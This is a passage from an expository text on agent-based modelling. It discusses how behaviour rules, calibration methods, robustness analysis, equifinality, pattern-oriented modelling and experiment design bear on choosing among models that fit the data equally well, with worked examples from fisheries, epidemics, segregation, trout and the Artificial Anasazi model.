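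Differences in behaviour rules explain several apparent contradictions in the literature. Killingback and Doebeli found that a grid promotes cooperation in the Snowdrift game, while Hauert and Doebeli found that it usually inhibits cooperation. Hauert and Doebeli attributed their result to the game's payoffs, which they thought prevented cooperators from forming clusters. Roca and colleagues point out that the first study used unconditional imitation and the second used the replicator rule. When the rule is the same, the results change smoothly from one game to the next.

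In an earlier comparison, Hauert concluded that the benefits of the grid hardly depended on the rule. According to Roca and colleagues, his simulations were too short. He ran them for 48 steps on a grid of 51 by 51, while the rules that involve chance need well over 1,000 steps to settle at that size. Several rules can therefore falsely appear to agree if the simulations stop before the slower ones settle.

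Changing the rules can also change which parameters matter. In the Stag Hunt under the replicator rule, whether the population ended up cooperating depended on the starting share of cooperators. Under unconditional imitation, the starting share made no difference within the tested range of one-third to two-thirds, because one small cluster of cooperators was enough to take over the grid. A sensitivity analysis of the starting share would therefore find a strong effect under the replicator rule and none under unconditional imitation.

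### Smooth preferences and segregation

Schelling's rule has a threshold, so a household is as content with 51% like neighbours as with 100%, and as discontented with 49% as with none. Elizabeth Bruch and Robert Mare (2006), in *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change*, tested what happens if each small change in a neighbourhood's racial composition instead makes it a little more or less attractive to households. In their simulations, high levels of segregation arose only with thresholds. In the surveys they examined, people's ratings of hypothetical neighbourhoods varied smoothly with racial composition. They concluded that preferences about race might not be enough to explain the segregation of American cities.

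In *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change* (2009), Arnout van de Rijt, David Siegel and Michael Macy re-analysed the model and disputed this conclusion. They argued that smooth preferences can also segregate a population, and that the outcome depends on how much chance affects households' choices. Bruch and Mare replied the same year in *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation*.

A much simpler model shows why chance makes the comparison difficult. Suppose there are two neighbourhoods and two groups of equal size. Households repeatedly reconsider where to live, and choose neighbourhood 1 over neighbourhood 2 with probability

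1 / (1 + exp[−β(u₁ − u₂)])

where u₁ and u₂ are the values that the household places on the neighbourhoods. When β is zero, the choice is a coin toss, and as β grows it follows the household's preferences more closely. Under the threshold rule, a neighbourhood is worth 1 if at least half its residents belong to the household's own group, and 0 otherwise. Under the smooth rule, it is worth the share of residents who belong to that group, so its value also runs from 0 to 1.

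When β is 1.5 under both rules and the groups start almost evenly mixed, the slightest imbalance grows under the threshold rule until 82% of each group lives in a single neighbourhood. Under the smooth rule, the imbalance dies away and the neighbourhoods stay mixed. Smooth preferences appear to prevent segregation.

But the same β does not represent equally strong preferences under the two rules. Suppose a survey asks people to choose between a neighbourhood with 75% of their own group and one with 25%. The values of the two neighbourhoods differ by 1 under the threshold rule and by only 0.5 under the smooth rule. With β at 1.5, the threshold rule predicts that 82% of people choose the first neighbourhood, while the smooth rule predicts 68%. If 82% actually choose it, β must be 3 for the smooth rule to match the survey. At that β, the smooth rule leads to about 93% of each group living in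 the same neighbourhood, so it now produces more segregation than the threshold rule.

In this model, smooth preferences cause segregation whenever β is above 2. Whether they do so in a real city therefore depends on how strongly people respond to small differences, which a survey can measure only if it asks about them. The example shows that a comparison of two rules can reverse when the modeller re-tunes them to the same evidence, but it doesn't establish which side was right about American cities.

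### One theory in several versions

A modeller who takes a rule from an established theory still has to choose how to program it. In the theory of planned behaviour, for example, people's intentions depend on their attitude to an action, what they think others expect of them, and how far they feel able to carry it out. In *One Theory – Many Formalizations*, Muelder and Filatova (2018) programmed different versions of this theory in a model of households deciding whether to install solar panels, and found that the results depended on the version.

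The theory doesn't specify a formula for combining the three influences. Suppose a household scores 0.9 for attitude, 0.2 for social expectations and 0.7 for ability, and installs panels if its intention is above 0.5. If the modeller averages the scores, the intention is 0.6 and the household installs them. Taking the lowest score gives 0.2 and multiplying the scores gives 0.13, so in both cases the household doesn't install them.

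Suppose that a publicity campaign raises the score for social expectations to 0.6. Under the averaging version, the household would have installed the panels even without the campaign. Under the weakest-score version, the campaign persuades it to install them. Under the multiplication version, the intention rises only to 0.38, which is too low for the household to install them. All three modellers could truthfully write that their agents follow the theory of planned behaviour.

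The cut-off of 0.5 is harder to reach in some of the three versions than in others, because multiplying numbers below one always gives a lower result than averaging them. A fair comparison would set the cut-off separately for each version, so that each matches the number of panels installed before the campaign. This would remove part of the difference, but the versions could still differ in which households respond to the campaign.

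Grimm and colleagues cite Muelder and Filatova in arguing that theories stated only in words are too ambiguous to test. They recommend at least writing down a theory's entities, variables and processes, even if nobody builds the simulation. They also support building models from interchangeable modules. For example, one program for modelling plants has alternative modules for growth and competition. If a behaviour rule has its own module, replacing it takes much less work, and the modeller is less likely to change something else by accident.

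### Whether agreement among models is evidence

*The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, by the biologist Richard Levins (1966), gives the classic argument for concluding that a result is true of the world when it persists through many changes of rule. Every model of a living population contains false simplifications, so it is hard to know whether a result comes from the essentials of the model or from one of the simplifications. Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways, and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". If the models all lead to the same result, it is less likely to depend on any one simplification.

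Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober (1993) criticised this argument in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*. If all the models imply a result and we know that one of them is true, the result must be true, but modellers rarely know this. If we know that all the models are false, it is unclear why their agreement should be evidence for the result. The models may also agree because they share a false assumption, and adding more models that share it will not reveal the mistake.

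A calculation shows how much damage a shared assumption can do. Suppose that each model has an 80% chance of giving the right answer to a yes-or-no question, whichever answer is right. One model that answers yes multiplies the odds in favour of yes by four, and if the models' errors are independent, three that answer yes multiply them by 4³ = 64. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that an assumption common to all the models forces them to answer yes regardless of the truth. Three models that answer yes then multiply the odds by only

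(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8³) / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2³) ≈ 3

With ten models, the figure falls to about 1.4. Ten independent models would all find the right answer only 11% of the time, so if all ten agree, the shared assumption becomes the more likely explanation. The numbers depend on the invented probabilities, but the example shows that counting models is a poor way to measure support.

Levins replied in 1993 that the models share a core, which the modeller has reason to believe, and differ in their other assumptions. If the core produces the result when combined with each alternative set of assumptions, and these alternatives cover all the plausible possibilities, then the result follows from the core. Michael Weisberg developed a similar defence in *Robustness Analysis* (2006). Modellers look for a result that several models share, and then for the structure that produces it. They conclude that if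 this structure is present in the world, and nothing else interferes, the result will occur. On Weisberg's account, comparing the models helps to establish this conditional, but researchers need separate evidence that the structure exists.

This answers Orzack and Sober's objection by claiming less. If the core is false, the conditional may still be true, but it does not apply to the world. The argument also requires the alternatives to cover the plausible possibilities, and the list of possible behaviour rules is never complete. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010) defended a related position for economics in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, arguing that finding the same result under different simplifying assumptions should make economists more confident that it depends on the substantive ones. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011) replied in *Buyer Beware* that economic models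 typically share many of their simplifying assumptions too, so the comparison cannot rule out that one of these is responsible for the result.

The debate implies that changing an assumption shared by all the alternative models is more useful than adding another model that keeps it. Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May varied several assumptions and found that cooperation persisted. But Roca and colleagues compared imitation rules across a wide range of games and found that most of the cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma depended on copying the best neighbour.

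Roca and colleagues' finding that grids promote cooperation in the Stag Hunt has better support. It held under all four imitation rules, and they identified a structure that could produce it. On grids where each player has eight neighbours, a player's neighbours are often neighbours of each other. A player who copies a successful cooperator will therefore probably have other cooperators nearby and do well too. On grids where each player has four neighbours, none of whom are neighbours of each other, results were close to those on random networks.

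However, all these players imitate others. Sysi-Aho and others studied Snowdrift players who instead chose the best response to what their neighbours were doing, and found that the grid had the opposite effect to the one Hauert and Doebeli found with imitation. The explanation for the Stag Hunt also depends on players copying successful neighbours, so people who work out their own best response might behave differently.

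## Finding other rules that produce the same pattern

Roca and colleagues compared imitation rules that other researchers had proposed. A modeller can also search for new rules and parameter values that reproduce the observed pattern just as well.

Ordinary calibration adjusts a model until its output matches the observations. It is a poor way to find other rules that produce the same pattern, because it usually stops at the best-fitting setting. When the data and replicates are noisy, that setting may fit best only by luck. Others that fit almost as well may predict something quite different once conditions change, as the two epidemic models did when the government limited contacts. The alternative is to decide in advance how close a fit has to be and keep every setting that meets that threshold.

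### How close is close enough

Let z be the observed value and m(x) the average output of n replicates at setting x. Even a correct model would not match z exactly. The measurement has an error, with variance Vₒ. The real system also went through only one of the histories that chance allowed, so it can lie as far from the average as a single replicate does, which adds the variance between replicates, Vᵣ. Estimating the average from n replicates adds a further Vᵣ/n. Dividing the gap by the combined standard deviation gives the implausibility of the setting:

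I(x) = |z − m(x)| / √(Vₒ + Vᵣ + Vᵣ/n)

Modellers commonly reject settings with an implausibility above 3, because at least 95% of any distribution with a single peak lies within three standard deviations of its mean. Many also add a variance for the model's simplifications. This variance is hard to estimate, and if it is set too high, almost any setting will pass.

If the model has several outputs, the modeller can set a tolerance for each or combine the errors into one weighted score. *Genetic algorithms for under-identified models* (2020), a blog post on calibration, recommends setting an acceptable spread for each output in advance, because weights make it hard to tell how close a fit is good enough.

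### Three ways to collect the acceptable fits

Beven and his colleague Andrew Binley proposed generalised likelihood uncertainty estimation, or GLUE, in 1992. It has four steps:

1. Draw many settings at random from their ranges and run the model at each.
2. Score each run against the observations. A common score is one minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared deviations of the observations from their own mean, so a perfect fit scores 1.
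3. Discard the settings that score below a threshold, such as 0.6.
4. Divide each remaining score by their total, and use the results as weights when combining predictions.

Statisticians have criticised these weights. Suppose two settings score 0.9 and 0.7 on 50 observations. GLUE gives them weights of 56% and 44%. A standard likelihood calculation with independent, normally distributed errors would favour the better one by 3²⁵, or about 850 billion to one. That ratio is far too high if the errors are not independent, and in a simulated history they seldom are, since a model that is too high one year is usually too high the next. But the GLUE weights have no clear meaning as probabilities. *Validation and Equifinality* acknowledges that a suitable likelihood is difficult to define when the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge.

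Approximate Bayesian computation avoids writing down a likelihood:

1. Draw a setting from a prior distribution, which expresses how plausible each value was before anybody saw the data.
2. Run the model once, with a new random seed.
3. Summarise the run by a few numbers, such as the final stock of fish.
4. Keep the setting if these numbers lie within a distance ε of the observed ones.
5. Repeat until there are enough accepted settings.

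Each draw is simulated once, so acceptance depends partly on random variation between runs, and a setting that often comes close to the data will be accepted often. If ε is very large, every draw is accepted and the result is the prior. As ε shrinks towards zero, the distribution of accepted settings approaches the correct one given the summary numbers, but the modeller needs more and more runs. Using a tolerance of ε is equivalent to assuming that the observation differs from the simulation by up to ε, with all differences in that range equally likely.

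History matching tries to rule out settings, without assigning probabilities to those that remain. The modeller fits a surrogate model to a first set of runs and uses it to calculate the implausibility of many thousands of other settings. The surrogate's variance is also included under the square root, so a setting is kept if the surrogate's prediction is still too uncertain to rule it out. The modeller discards settings with an implausibility above 3, runs the simulation again within the remaining region, and fits a better surrogate there. The modeller repeats these steps until the surrogate's variance is small compared with the other terms.

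Sometimes no setting survives, which shows that the model cannot match the data within the stated errors. Modellers can miss this failure when they use approximate Bayesian computation, because they often set ε so that the closest 1% of runs pass, however badly the model fits.

### Ridges and identifiability

Suppose that in a fishery the stock grows by a factor g between rounds, and the fleet catches a share h of it each round. Below the maximum, every round multiplies the stock by g(1 − h). The stock starts at 100, and a survey after five rounds puts it at 33. If the standard deviation is 3 for the survey and 4 for replicate noise, the combined figure is 5, and an implausibility limit of 3 accepts any setting that predicts between 18 and 48. The modeller draws g uniformly between 1 and 3 and h uniformly between 0 and 1. Here is what survives at that tolerance and at two narrower ones:

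| Tolerance | Settings accepted | Growth factor g | Share caught h |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±15 | 8.4% | 1 to 3 | 0.14 to 0.76 |
| ±5 | 2.7% | 1 to 3 | 0.18 to 0.74 |
| ±1 | 0.5% | 1 to 3 | 0.19 to 0.73 |

Tightening the tolerance removes most of the settings but hardly narrows the range of either parameter. The remaining settings lie in a band around the curve g(1 − h) = 0.8, and a stricter tolerance makes the band thinner but not shorter. The narrowest tolerance, ±1, is also too strict given the noise, because with a combined standard deviation of 5, even the true setting would fail it about 84% of the time.

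A parameter is identifiable if different values lead to different distributions of the observed outputs, so that enough data would determine it. Here neither g nor h is identifiable, because changing one can offset any change in the other. More surveys of a declining stock would give a more accurate estimate of the product of g and h but could not separate the two. In other models, two parameters have different effects that are too small to detect in noisy data, and more data would then help.

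A scatterplot of the accepted settings shows the ridge as a narrow curved band. Separate histograms of g and h hide it, because each shows a wide spread of accepted values, even though changing one parameter alone can greatly change the result. For example, raising g from 2 to 2.5 while h stays at 0.6 stops the decline completely. Both parameters would have large total-order indices, so a sensitivity analysis cannot show whether the data can determine an input. With many parameters, it is more practical to fix one at a series of values, find the best fit at each by adjusting the others, and plot the error. A flat line means that the data do not determine that parameter.

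If the government halves the catch, each round multiplies the stock by g(1 − h/2). On the ridge this equals (g + 0.8)/2, so the stock recovers if g is above 1.2 and keeps falling if g is below 1.2. With the narrowest tolerance, the stock recovers under about 83% of the accepted settings. If the modeller had drawn g from between 1 and 1.5, that share would have been 55%, and the accepted settings would have fit the survey equally well.

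### Searching for different models on purpose

Random sampling becomes wasteful as the number of parameters grows. If each of ten parameters had to fall within a particular third of its range, only one random setting in 59,049 would qualify. An evolutionary search, or genetic algorithm, needs fewer runs. It discards the worst settings in a population and makes new ones by combining and altering the rest, but the whole population tends to end up close to one good fit.

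Williams, Guikema and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing model equifinality for robust policy analysis in complex socio-environmental systems*, used an algorithm that searches for models that fit well but differ from each other in their parameters, their structure or both. It maintains separate populations of candidate models and breaks ties in favour of diversity. They applied it to an agent-based model of smallholder farmers, which they used to compare strategies for making farms more resilient. The effects of the strategies were consistent across the diverse models, which supported a stronger conclusion than one calibrated model would have allowed.

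*Genetic algorithms for under-identified models* praises the approach but objects to the paper's use of a median and a confidence interval to plot the predictions. The search was designed to find models that differ, so there is no reason to think they are equally likely to be right. In the fishery, a search that spaced its models evenly along the ridge from g = 1 to g = 3 would predict recovery in 90% of them, compared with 83% for random sampling, but neither figure is the probability of recovery.

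The post suggests three ways to use such a set. The modeller can add prior probabilities, which means returning to approximate Bayesian computation, or group the models into a few scenarios for planning. The strictest option is to trust only the predictions that all the models share. In the fishery, every accepted setting predicts that halving the catch will at least slow the decline, but predictions about recovery differ. Shared predictions are less reliable if the search stops early, because it may miss models that predict something else.

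In *Addressing equifinality in agent-based modeling*, Choi, Crooks and colleagues (2024) used additional data to reduce the number of acceptable parameter settings. They simulated people walking indoors, where the data may only include the number of people in each part of the floor. Someone circling within one large grid cell produces the same counts as someone standing still there, so these counts cannot determine how people move. They calibrated the parameters in successive rounds against three outcomes: the number of grid cells each person crossed, the number of people in each cell of a fine grid over time, and the same count for a coarse grid. They used sensitivity analysis to guide the search, which reduced the computation needed.

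They selected the final combination by its accuracy on data they had not used for fitting. This protects against parameters that only fit noise in the training data. It protects less against equifinality, because settings that produce the same movements under the same conditions will score equally well. A search in rounds can also discard a good setting early and never return to it, so the first tolerance should be wide.

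### Assembling and breeding rules

The same idea applies to behaviour rules. Epstein (2023), in *Inverse Generative Social Science*, proposes starting from the macro pattern and letting a computer evolve rules that generate it, instead of writing the rules by hand. He had suggested this in a 1992 memo to the Santa Fe Institute. The modeller has to specify the target pattern, the parts that rules can be made from, the permitted ways to combine them, a measure of fit, an evolutionary algorithm and a stopping condition.

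Epstein expects the search to find several rules that produce the pattern, and regards this as the purpose of the search. Choosing between these rules requires new data or experiments on individual behaviour.

In one example, Gunaratne and others looked for rules that would keep neighbourhoods mixed in a version of Schelling's model. The rules could combine factors such as the share of like neighbours, the age of the neighbourhood, its distance and the household's past tendency to move. The best rule used only the household's tendency to move and the share of like neighbours, and scored 0.305 on an index of mixing with a maximum of 0.333. The second-best rule was much more complicated and scored 0.226. Schelling's own rule, which produces segregation, scored 0.061.

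The best-fitting rule isn't always simple. In a model of drinking in New York State, it contained square roots nested three deep, and the simplest of the top eight rules fitted worst of the eight. In *Examining inverse generative social science to study targets of interest*, Chesney, Jaffer and Pasley (2024) applied the approach to two studies of conflict. They count the potential to interpret the resulting models among its main advantages. The drinking rules suggest that this potential depends on limiting the rules' complexity, either by capping their size or by penalizing complexity in the measure of fit.

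### Farm choice in the Artificial Anasazi model

Gunaratne and Garibay (2020), in *Evolutionary model discovery of causal factors behind the socio-agricultural behavior*, applied such a search to Artificial Anasazi, the model of Long House Valley that Epstein and others built. A household in the model needs a new farm plot when it splits off from its parent household or when its old plot no longer feeds it. In the original model, it takes the nearest available plot. Gunaratne and Garibay replaced only this rule.

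Their rules score every available plot, and the household moves to the one with the highest score. The score uses nine factors, most of them scaled from 0 to 1, including soil quality, last year's yield, nearby water, the number of households nearby, and whether the plot lies in a different zone of the valley. The search combines these factors by adding and subtracting them, and repeating a factor gives it more weight. The search also selects whether households know about every plot, or only those known to their relatives, their neighbours or the most successful farmers.

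Suppose the rule is quality + neighbours + different zone. A plot in the household's own zone with a quality of 0.9 and a neighbour score of 0.4 gets a total of 1.3. A plot in another zone with scores of 0.5 and 0.2 gets 1.7, because being in a different zone adds 1, so the household chooses the poorer land. The program stores each rule as a tree, with the factors at the ends of the branches and the plus and minus signs where the branches join. Mutation changes part of a tree, for example by replacing "different zone" with "water", and the household might then choose the first plot. Crossover swaps branches between two trees. Rules that bring the simulated number of households closer to the archaeological estimates are more likely to become parents of new rules.

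Gunaratne and Garibay ran the search 20 times, each with 50 rules over 100 generations. They drew the model's other parameters from within 5% of previously calibrated values. In 15 of the 20 searches, the best rule had an error below 733.6, the lowest anyone had achieved by calibrating the original model. This figure makes sense as the square root of the summed squared errors over 550 years, which corresponds to an error of about 31 households in a typical year. Gunaratne and Garibay call it a root-mean-square error, but a typical error of over 700 households would be impossible in so small a valley.

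The winning rules had little in common. Three rules that each used a single factor (soil quality, last year's yield or a preference for another zone) won at least one search each, with best errors of 706, 714 and 715. The lowest error, 687, came from a rule with six factors. Gunaratne and Garibay analysed the whole set of rules instead of choosing one winner. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict a rule's error from the weights it gave to the factors. Soil quality was the most important factor, followed by the presence of other households, distance and a change of zone. *Inferring mechanisms of response prioritization on social media under information overload* defends using the whole set because a single best rule is not always easy to reach or recognise.

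Gunaratne and Garibay conclude that their results falsify the assumption that closeness alone determined where households farmed. That is too strong, since finding a better-fitting rule does not show that households followed it. It is also unclear what the distance factor means, because the paper defines it so that closer plots score higher but later treats a positive weight on it as a preference for plots farther away. Two searches ended with distance as the only factor, which is either the original rule or its opposite, depending on the definition.

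### Rules that fit by accident

A search that tries thousands of rules will favour those that were lucky in the runs used to score them. If 50 rules are equally good and their errors vary by chance with a standard deviation of 20, the lowest error will be about 45 below the average, which will look to the modeller like an improvement.

In the Anasazi results, the rule that considers only whether a plot is in a different zone won four searches, with errors of 715, 724, 730 and 753. These errors span a range of 38, and the winning errors from all 20 searches span only 68. Much of the apparent difference between rules may therefore come from random seeds and the small changes in parameters. The lowest median error for any combination of weights on soil quality and neighbours was 985, far above the winning errors, although the rules behind that median could also contain other factors.

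The simplest check is to run the winning rules again with new seeds and ignore their original scores. Gunaratne and Garibay did something similar when they built three rules from the factors that the random forest had identified and compared each one with the original rule over 100 runs. All three had significantly lower errors. The comparison, if anything, favored the original rule, because the parameters stayed close to values calibrated for it. But the new runs used the same population record as the search, so they don't test whether the rules would fit other data.

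To test that, a modeller needs observations that the search has not used. For the Anasazi, a modeller could breed rules on the years up to 1100 and score them on the later years. Setting aside individual years at random would be a much weaker test, because the population in any year is close to that of the years before and after. Data from another valley would be a better test still, if it has comparable records.

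Testing the search on a problem with a known answer is also useful. The modeller chooses a rule, generates an artificial population record with it, and runs the search on that record. If the search finds many different rules with equally low errors, the modeller cannot identify the rule from the household count, even when the rest of the model is exactly right. If the search never finds the chosen rule or one that fits as well, it is too short or the scores are too noisy.

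### The null model

A null model leaves out the behaviour whose importance the modeller wants to test. This comparison usually takes less computation than any other test, because it needs few runs or none. If the null model fits almost as well as the full one, the fit provides little support for the behaviour rules.

Janssen (2009), in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, used a null model to test the whole agent-based part of the model. It assumes that the number of households each year equals the valley's carrying capacity, which is the number of plots that can feed a household. It does not simulate households moving, storing maize or having children. Janssen found that how well the full model matched the archaeological record depended on two parameters that adjust this capacity, and that the agents' behaviour added only a modest improvement.

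The harvest adjustment multiplies all harvests, and the harvest variation determines how much they vary. A household needs 800 kg of maize a year, and a plot in the best part of the valley floor yields 821 kg in an ordinary year, multiplied by its soil quality and the adjustment. With the default adjustment of 1 and variation of 0.1, a plot needs a quality of 0.97 to feed a household, and about 60% of these plots reach it if quality is normally distributed around 1. With Janssen's calibrated values of 0.56 and 0.4, a plot needs a quality of 1.74, and only 3% are good enough. That share rises to about 28% in the wettest years and falls to 0.05% in the driest. The two parameters therefore determine how strongly the reconstructed rainfall raises and lowers the population, before any household makes a decision.

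Janssen also calibrated the null model separately, which makes the comparison fair. Adding the agents hardly changed the best-fitting values. The best harvest adjustment was 0.54 or 0.56 for the null model, depending on how he measured the error, and 0.56 for the agent model. The best variation was 0.4 for both.

In 2010, Forrest Stonedahl and Uri Wilensky used a genetic algorithm to search for parameter settings that fitted the historical curve badly. They found that changing several parameters together, each by no more than 10% from its calibrated value, could produce a very different population history. The household rules were the same in all these runs, so they reproduce the historical curve only with carefully chosen parameter values.

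A modeller can report the contribution of the behaviour rules as the share of the null model's error that they remove:

1 − (error of the full model / error of the null model)

If the null model missed by 35 households in a typical year and the full model by 31, the rules would remove about 11% of the error. This comparison is more informative than the full model's error alone, which cannot show how much of the fit comes from the climate data.

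Janssen's result may also explain why the farm-choice rules that scored best in the search were so different. If the household count mainly reflects how many people the land could feed, it contains little information about how households chose their plots. Settlement locations could contain more, but Gunaratne and Garibay did not test whether their rules reproduced them.

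## Choosing between rules that fit equally well

In the fishery of the previous section, surveys of the stock could determine only the product g(1 − h), where g is the growth factor and h is the share of the fish caught each round. The harbour's landing records would make it possible to calculate each separately. If the fleet landed 60 fish when the stock was 100, h is 0.6, and since the product is 0.8, g must be 2. Such records often exist already, so a modeller with several rival rule sets should look for further patterns in existing records before collecting new data. Observing individual behaviour usually costs more, and experimenting on the system costs the most.

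### Further patterns at other levels

In what ecologists call pattern-oriented modelling, the modeller collects several patterns, some about individuals and some about groups or the whole population, and keeps the rules that reproduce all of them. Grimm, Revilla and colleagues (2005), in *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems*, present this as a general strategy for working out how such systems are organised. Each pattern may be weak evidence by itself because many rules could produce it. But a parameter change that improves the fit to one pattern often worsens the fit to another, so few rules reproduce them all.

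Railsback and Harvey (2002), in *Analysis of Habitat-Selection Rules Using an Individual-Based Model*, used six patterns to compare three rules for how trout choose where to feed. They modelled a 184-metre stretch of a Californian stream as a set of cells with different depths and water speeds. Each day, every fish moves to the best cell within reach, and larger fish eat first. The three rules differ only in what "best" means:

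- Growth: the cell where the fish would grow fastest today.
- Survival: the cell where the fish is least likely to die today from causes other than starvation.
- Expected maturity: the cell with the highest product of three numbers, namely the chance of surviving other dangers for 90 days, the chance of not starving in that time, and the fraction of adult size the fish would reach.

Railsback and Harvey took the patterns from published studies of real fish and set the criteria for success in advance. They had calibrated the model only to give reasonable growth and survival rates, not to match the patterns.

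| Pattern in real trout | Growth | Survival | Expected maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest fish holds the best feeding site, and the next largest takes over if it is removed | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fish move to the stream's edge in a flood and return afterwards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Young trout use faster water when a larger species competes with them | Yes | No | Yes |
| Young trout move to shallower, faster water when predatory fish are present | No | Yes | Yes |
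| Adults use faster water in warmer seasons | No | No | Yes |
| Adults accept more danger to get food when food becomes scarce | No | No | Yes |

The flood did not help distinguish between the rules, because it made the middle of the stream bad for both growth and survival. Under the survival rule, all the fish crowded into the safest cell and no feeding order could form, because fish use up a cell's food but not its safety.

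The scarce-food test shows why expected maturity was the only rule to pass all six tests. Railsback and Harvey cut the food by two-thirds everywhere. Fish following the growth rule stayed where they were, because their cells were still the best for growth. Under expected maturity, four of the five fish moved from cells with a daily survival chance above 0.998 to one where it was 0.996. Over 90 days, those survival chances become about 84% and 70%, so the safer cell is better when food is plentiful. If scarcity then reduced the chance of not starving to 50% in the safer cell and 90% in the riskier one, multiplying by the 90-day survival chances would give 0.42 and 0.63, and an adult fish would move.

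The result is a little less decisive than it looks, even though expected maturity reproduced all six patterns. With predators present, young fish following this rule moved to shallower water, but the average speed of the water they occupied hardly changed (from 20.5 to 21 cm per second). Railsback and Harvey still counted this as a success, explaining that their stream had shallow water at many speeds. The two patterns that only expected maturity reproduced both test whether fish take future starvation into account, so another forward-looking rule might well have reproduced them too.

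A model can pass tests on individual behaviour and still get the population wrong. Railsback, Harvey and colleagues (2002) reproduced several population patterns in *Population-level analysis and validation of an individual-based cutthroat trout model*, but not the observed variability of different age classes. They suggest that the mismatch might be due to differences between sites, more random predation than they assumed, or errors in the field estimates of age.

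### How much each pattern is worth

Rules seldom produce a pattern always or never. The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the pattern under one rule set divided by its probability under the other. If two rule sets produce a pattern with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, observing it favours the first by 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1 to 1. This is almost no evidence, although both rule sets fit well. If they produce a second pattern with probabilities 0.7 and 0.1, that pattern favours the first by 7 to 1. Together the two patterns give

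(0.9 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 7.9

provided that they are independent given each rule set. This means that, among replicates of the same rule set, those that show one pattern are no more likely than the rest to show the other. A modeller who considered the two rule sets equally plausible beforehand, and ruled out all others, should now give the first a probability of about 89%.

Correlated patterns usually provide less evidence than independent ones because they partly repeat each other. Suppose the modeller adds a third pattern, also with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1. If it were independent, the combined ratio would rise to 55 to 1. But if it appears in exactly the same replicates as the second pattern, as might happen with a fleet's annual catch and its average monthly catch, it adds nothing, and the ratio stays at 7.9 to 1. The modeller can avoid assuming independence by counting the replicates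 that show all the patterns. This also covers the less common case in which two patterns occur together under one rule set but hardly ever under the other, which makes the combination stronger evidence than the product suggests.

The smaller probability needs the most careful estimate. If 10 of 100 replicates of the rival show a pattern, its true probability could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.16, so an estimated ratio of 7 to 1 could be anything from 4 to 17. If none of the 100 shows the pattern, the true probability could still be as high as 0.03, so this result does not make the ratio infinite.

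When a rule set has many acceptable parameter settings, its probability of producing a pattern is the average over those settings, weighted by their plausibility. If one setting produces the pattern 70% of the time and four equally plausible ones never do, the probability is 14%. Using the best setting instead would favour rule sets with more parameters to adjust. Patterns that the modeller has already used for calibration should not count again.

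### Observing individuals

When further patterns don't show which behaviour rules to choose, the modeller can check the rules directly. A survey of daily contacts would be enough to choose between the two epidemic models. For language-model agents, logs of what each agent saw and wrote can provide some of this evidence.

A few such observations can be worth more than a long series of totals. Suppose captains either imitate whoever caught most last round or adjust their catch independently. Under imitation, 90% of the changes in a captain's catch are towards the leader's, compared with 50% under independent adjustment. If nine out of ten recorded changes are towards the leader's catch, they favour imitation by

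(0.9⁹ × 0.1) / 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 40

to 1. This again assumes that the observations are independent. If a shoal arrives and everybody catches more, several captains will move towards the leader without copying anyone. It would be more convincing to compare captains who knew the leader's catch with others on the same fishing ground who didn't.

Asking people about their rules is easier than observing how they behave, but people may not know why they acted as they did. People may also behave differently in a laboratory than in the real setting, and the few people researchers can observe may behave differently from everybody else.

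### Picking the experiment

If rival rules remain, the modeller can list feasible interventions, simulate each rule under each one, and compare the predictions to choose an intervention for which they differ.

Suppose that 1,000 people in a large population are infected when the intervention begins. The two epidemic models predict roughly the following numbers of infected people two weeks later:

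| Intervention | Ten contacts, 3% chance each | Three contacts, 10% chance each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,100 | 4,100 |
| Masks that halve the chance of transmission | 500 | 500 |
| Limit of eight contacts a day | 1,800 | 4,100 |
| Limit of five | 500 | 4,100 |
| Limit of three | 200 | 4,100 |
| Limit of two | 140 | 1,000 |

Masks have a large effect but don't help tell the models apart. A limit of three contacts gives the largest difference between the models. A stricter limit reduces the difference because it begins to affect the second model too. A limit of five separates the models almost as well and would be easier for people to follow, so it is probably the better experiment.

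The size of the difference must be judged against the variation in the results. For two rivals with mean predictions m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, a simple score is

D = |m₁ − m₂| / √(s₁² + s₂²)

The standard deviations should include measurement error and the variation across each rival's replicates and acceptable parameter settings. Suppose two rivals predict 100 and 160 in one experiment, each with a standard deviation of 60, and 20 and 30 in another, each with a standard deviation of 3. The first experiment has the larger difference, but the second is more informative because its D is 2.4, compared with 0.7 for the first. The modeller should record the predictions before the experiment, since it is often easy to adjust the model that predicted less accurately until it fits.

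### When the choice does not matter

Equifinality does no harm if the competing models produce the same relevant output under all the conditions the claim covers. A government deciding only whether to recommend masks does not need to know which of the two epidemic models is right.

The best-known example, from economics, is Gode and Sunder's (1993) *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero Intelligence Traders*. They simulated a double auction, a market in which buyers and sellers can announce offers at any time and a trade occurs when a bid meets an asking price. Their "zero-intelligence" traders made random offers within limits. Buyers bid between zero and the good's value to them, and sellers asked between the good's cost to them and a fixed maximum. The market was still close to 100% efficient, meaning that traders obtained nearly all the possible gains from trade. Gode and Sunder concluded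 that the efficiency came mainly from the market's structure, not the traders' reasoning.

An example adapted from *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand* (Brewer, Huang and colleagues, 1999) makes this less surprising. Seven buyers value a good at 140, 125, 110, 95, 80, 65 and 50, and seven sellers have costs of 30, 35, 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60. Each wants to trade one unit. The total gain is the sum of the trading buyers' values minus the sum of the trading sellers' costs, so it does not depend on who trades with whom. The largest possible gain is 360, when everyone trades except the buyer at 50 and the seller at 60. If nobody trades at a loss and trading continues until no gains remain, the worst outcome is that all seven pairs trade for a total gain of 350, so efficiency cannot fall below 97%.

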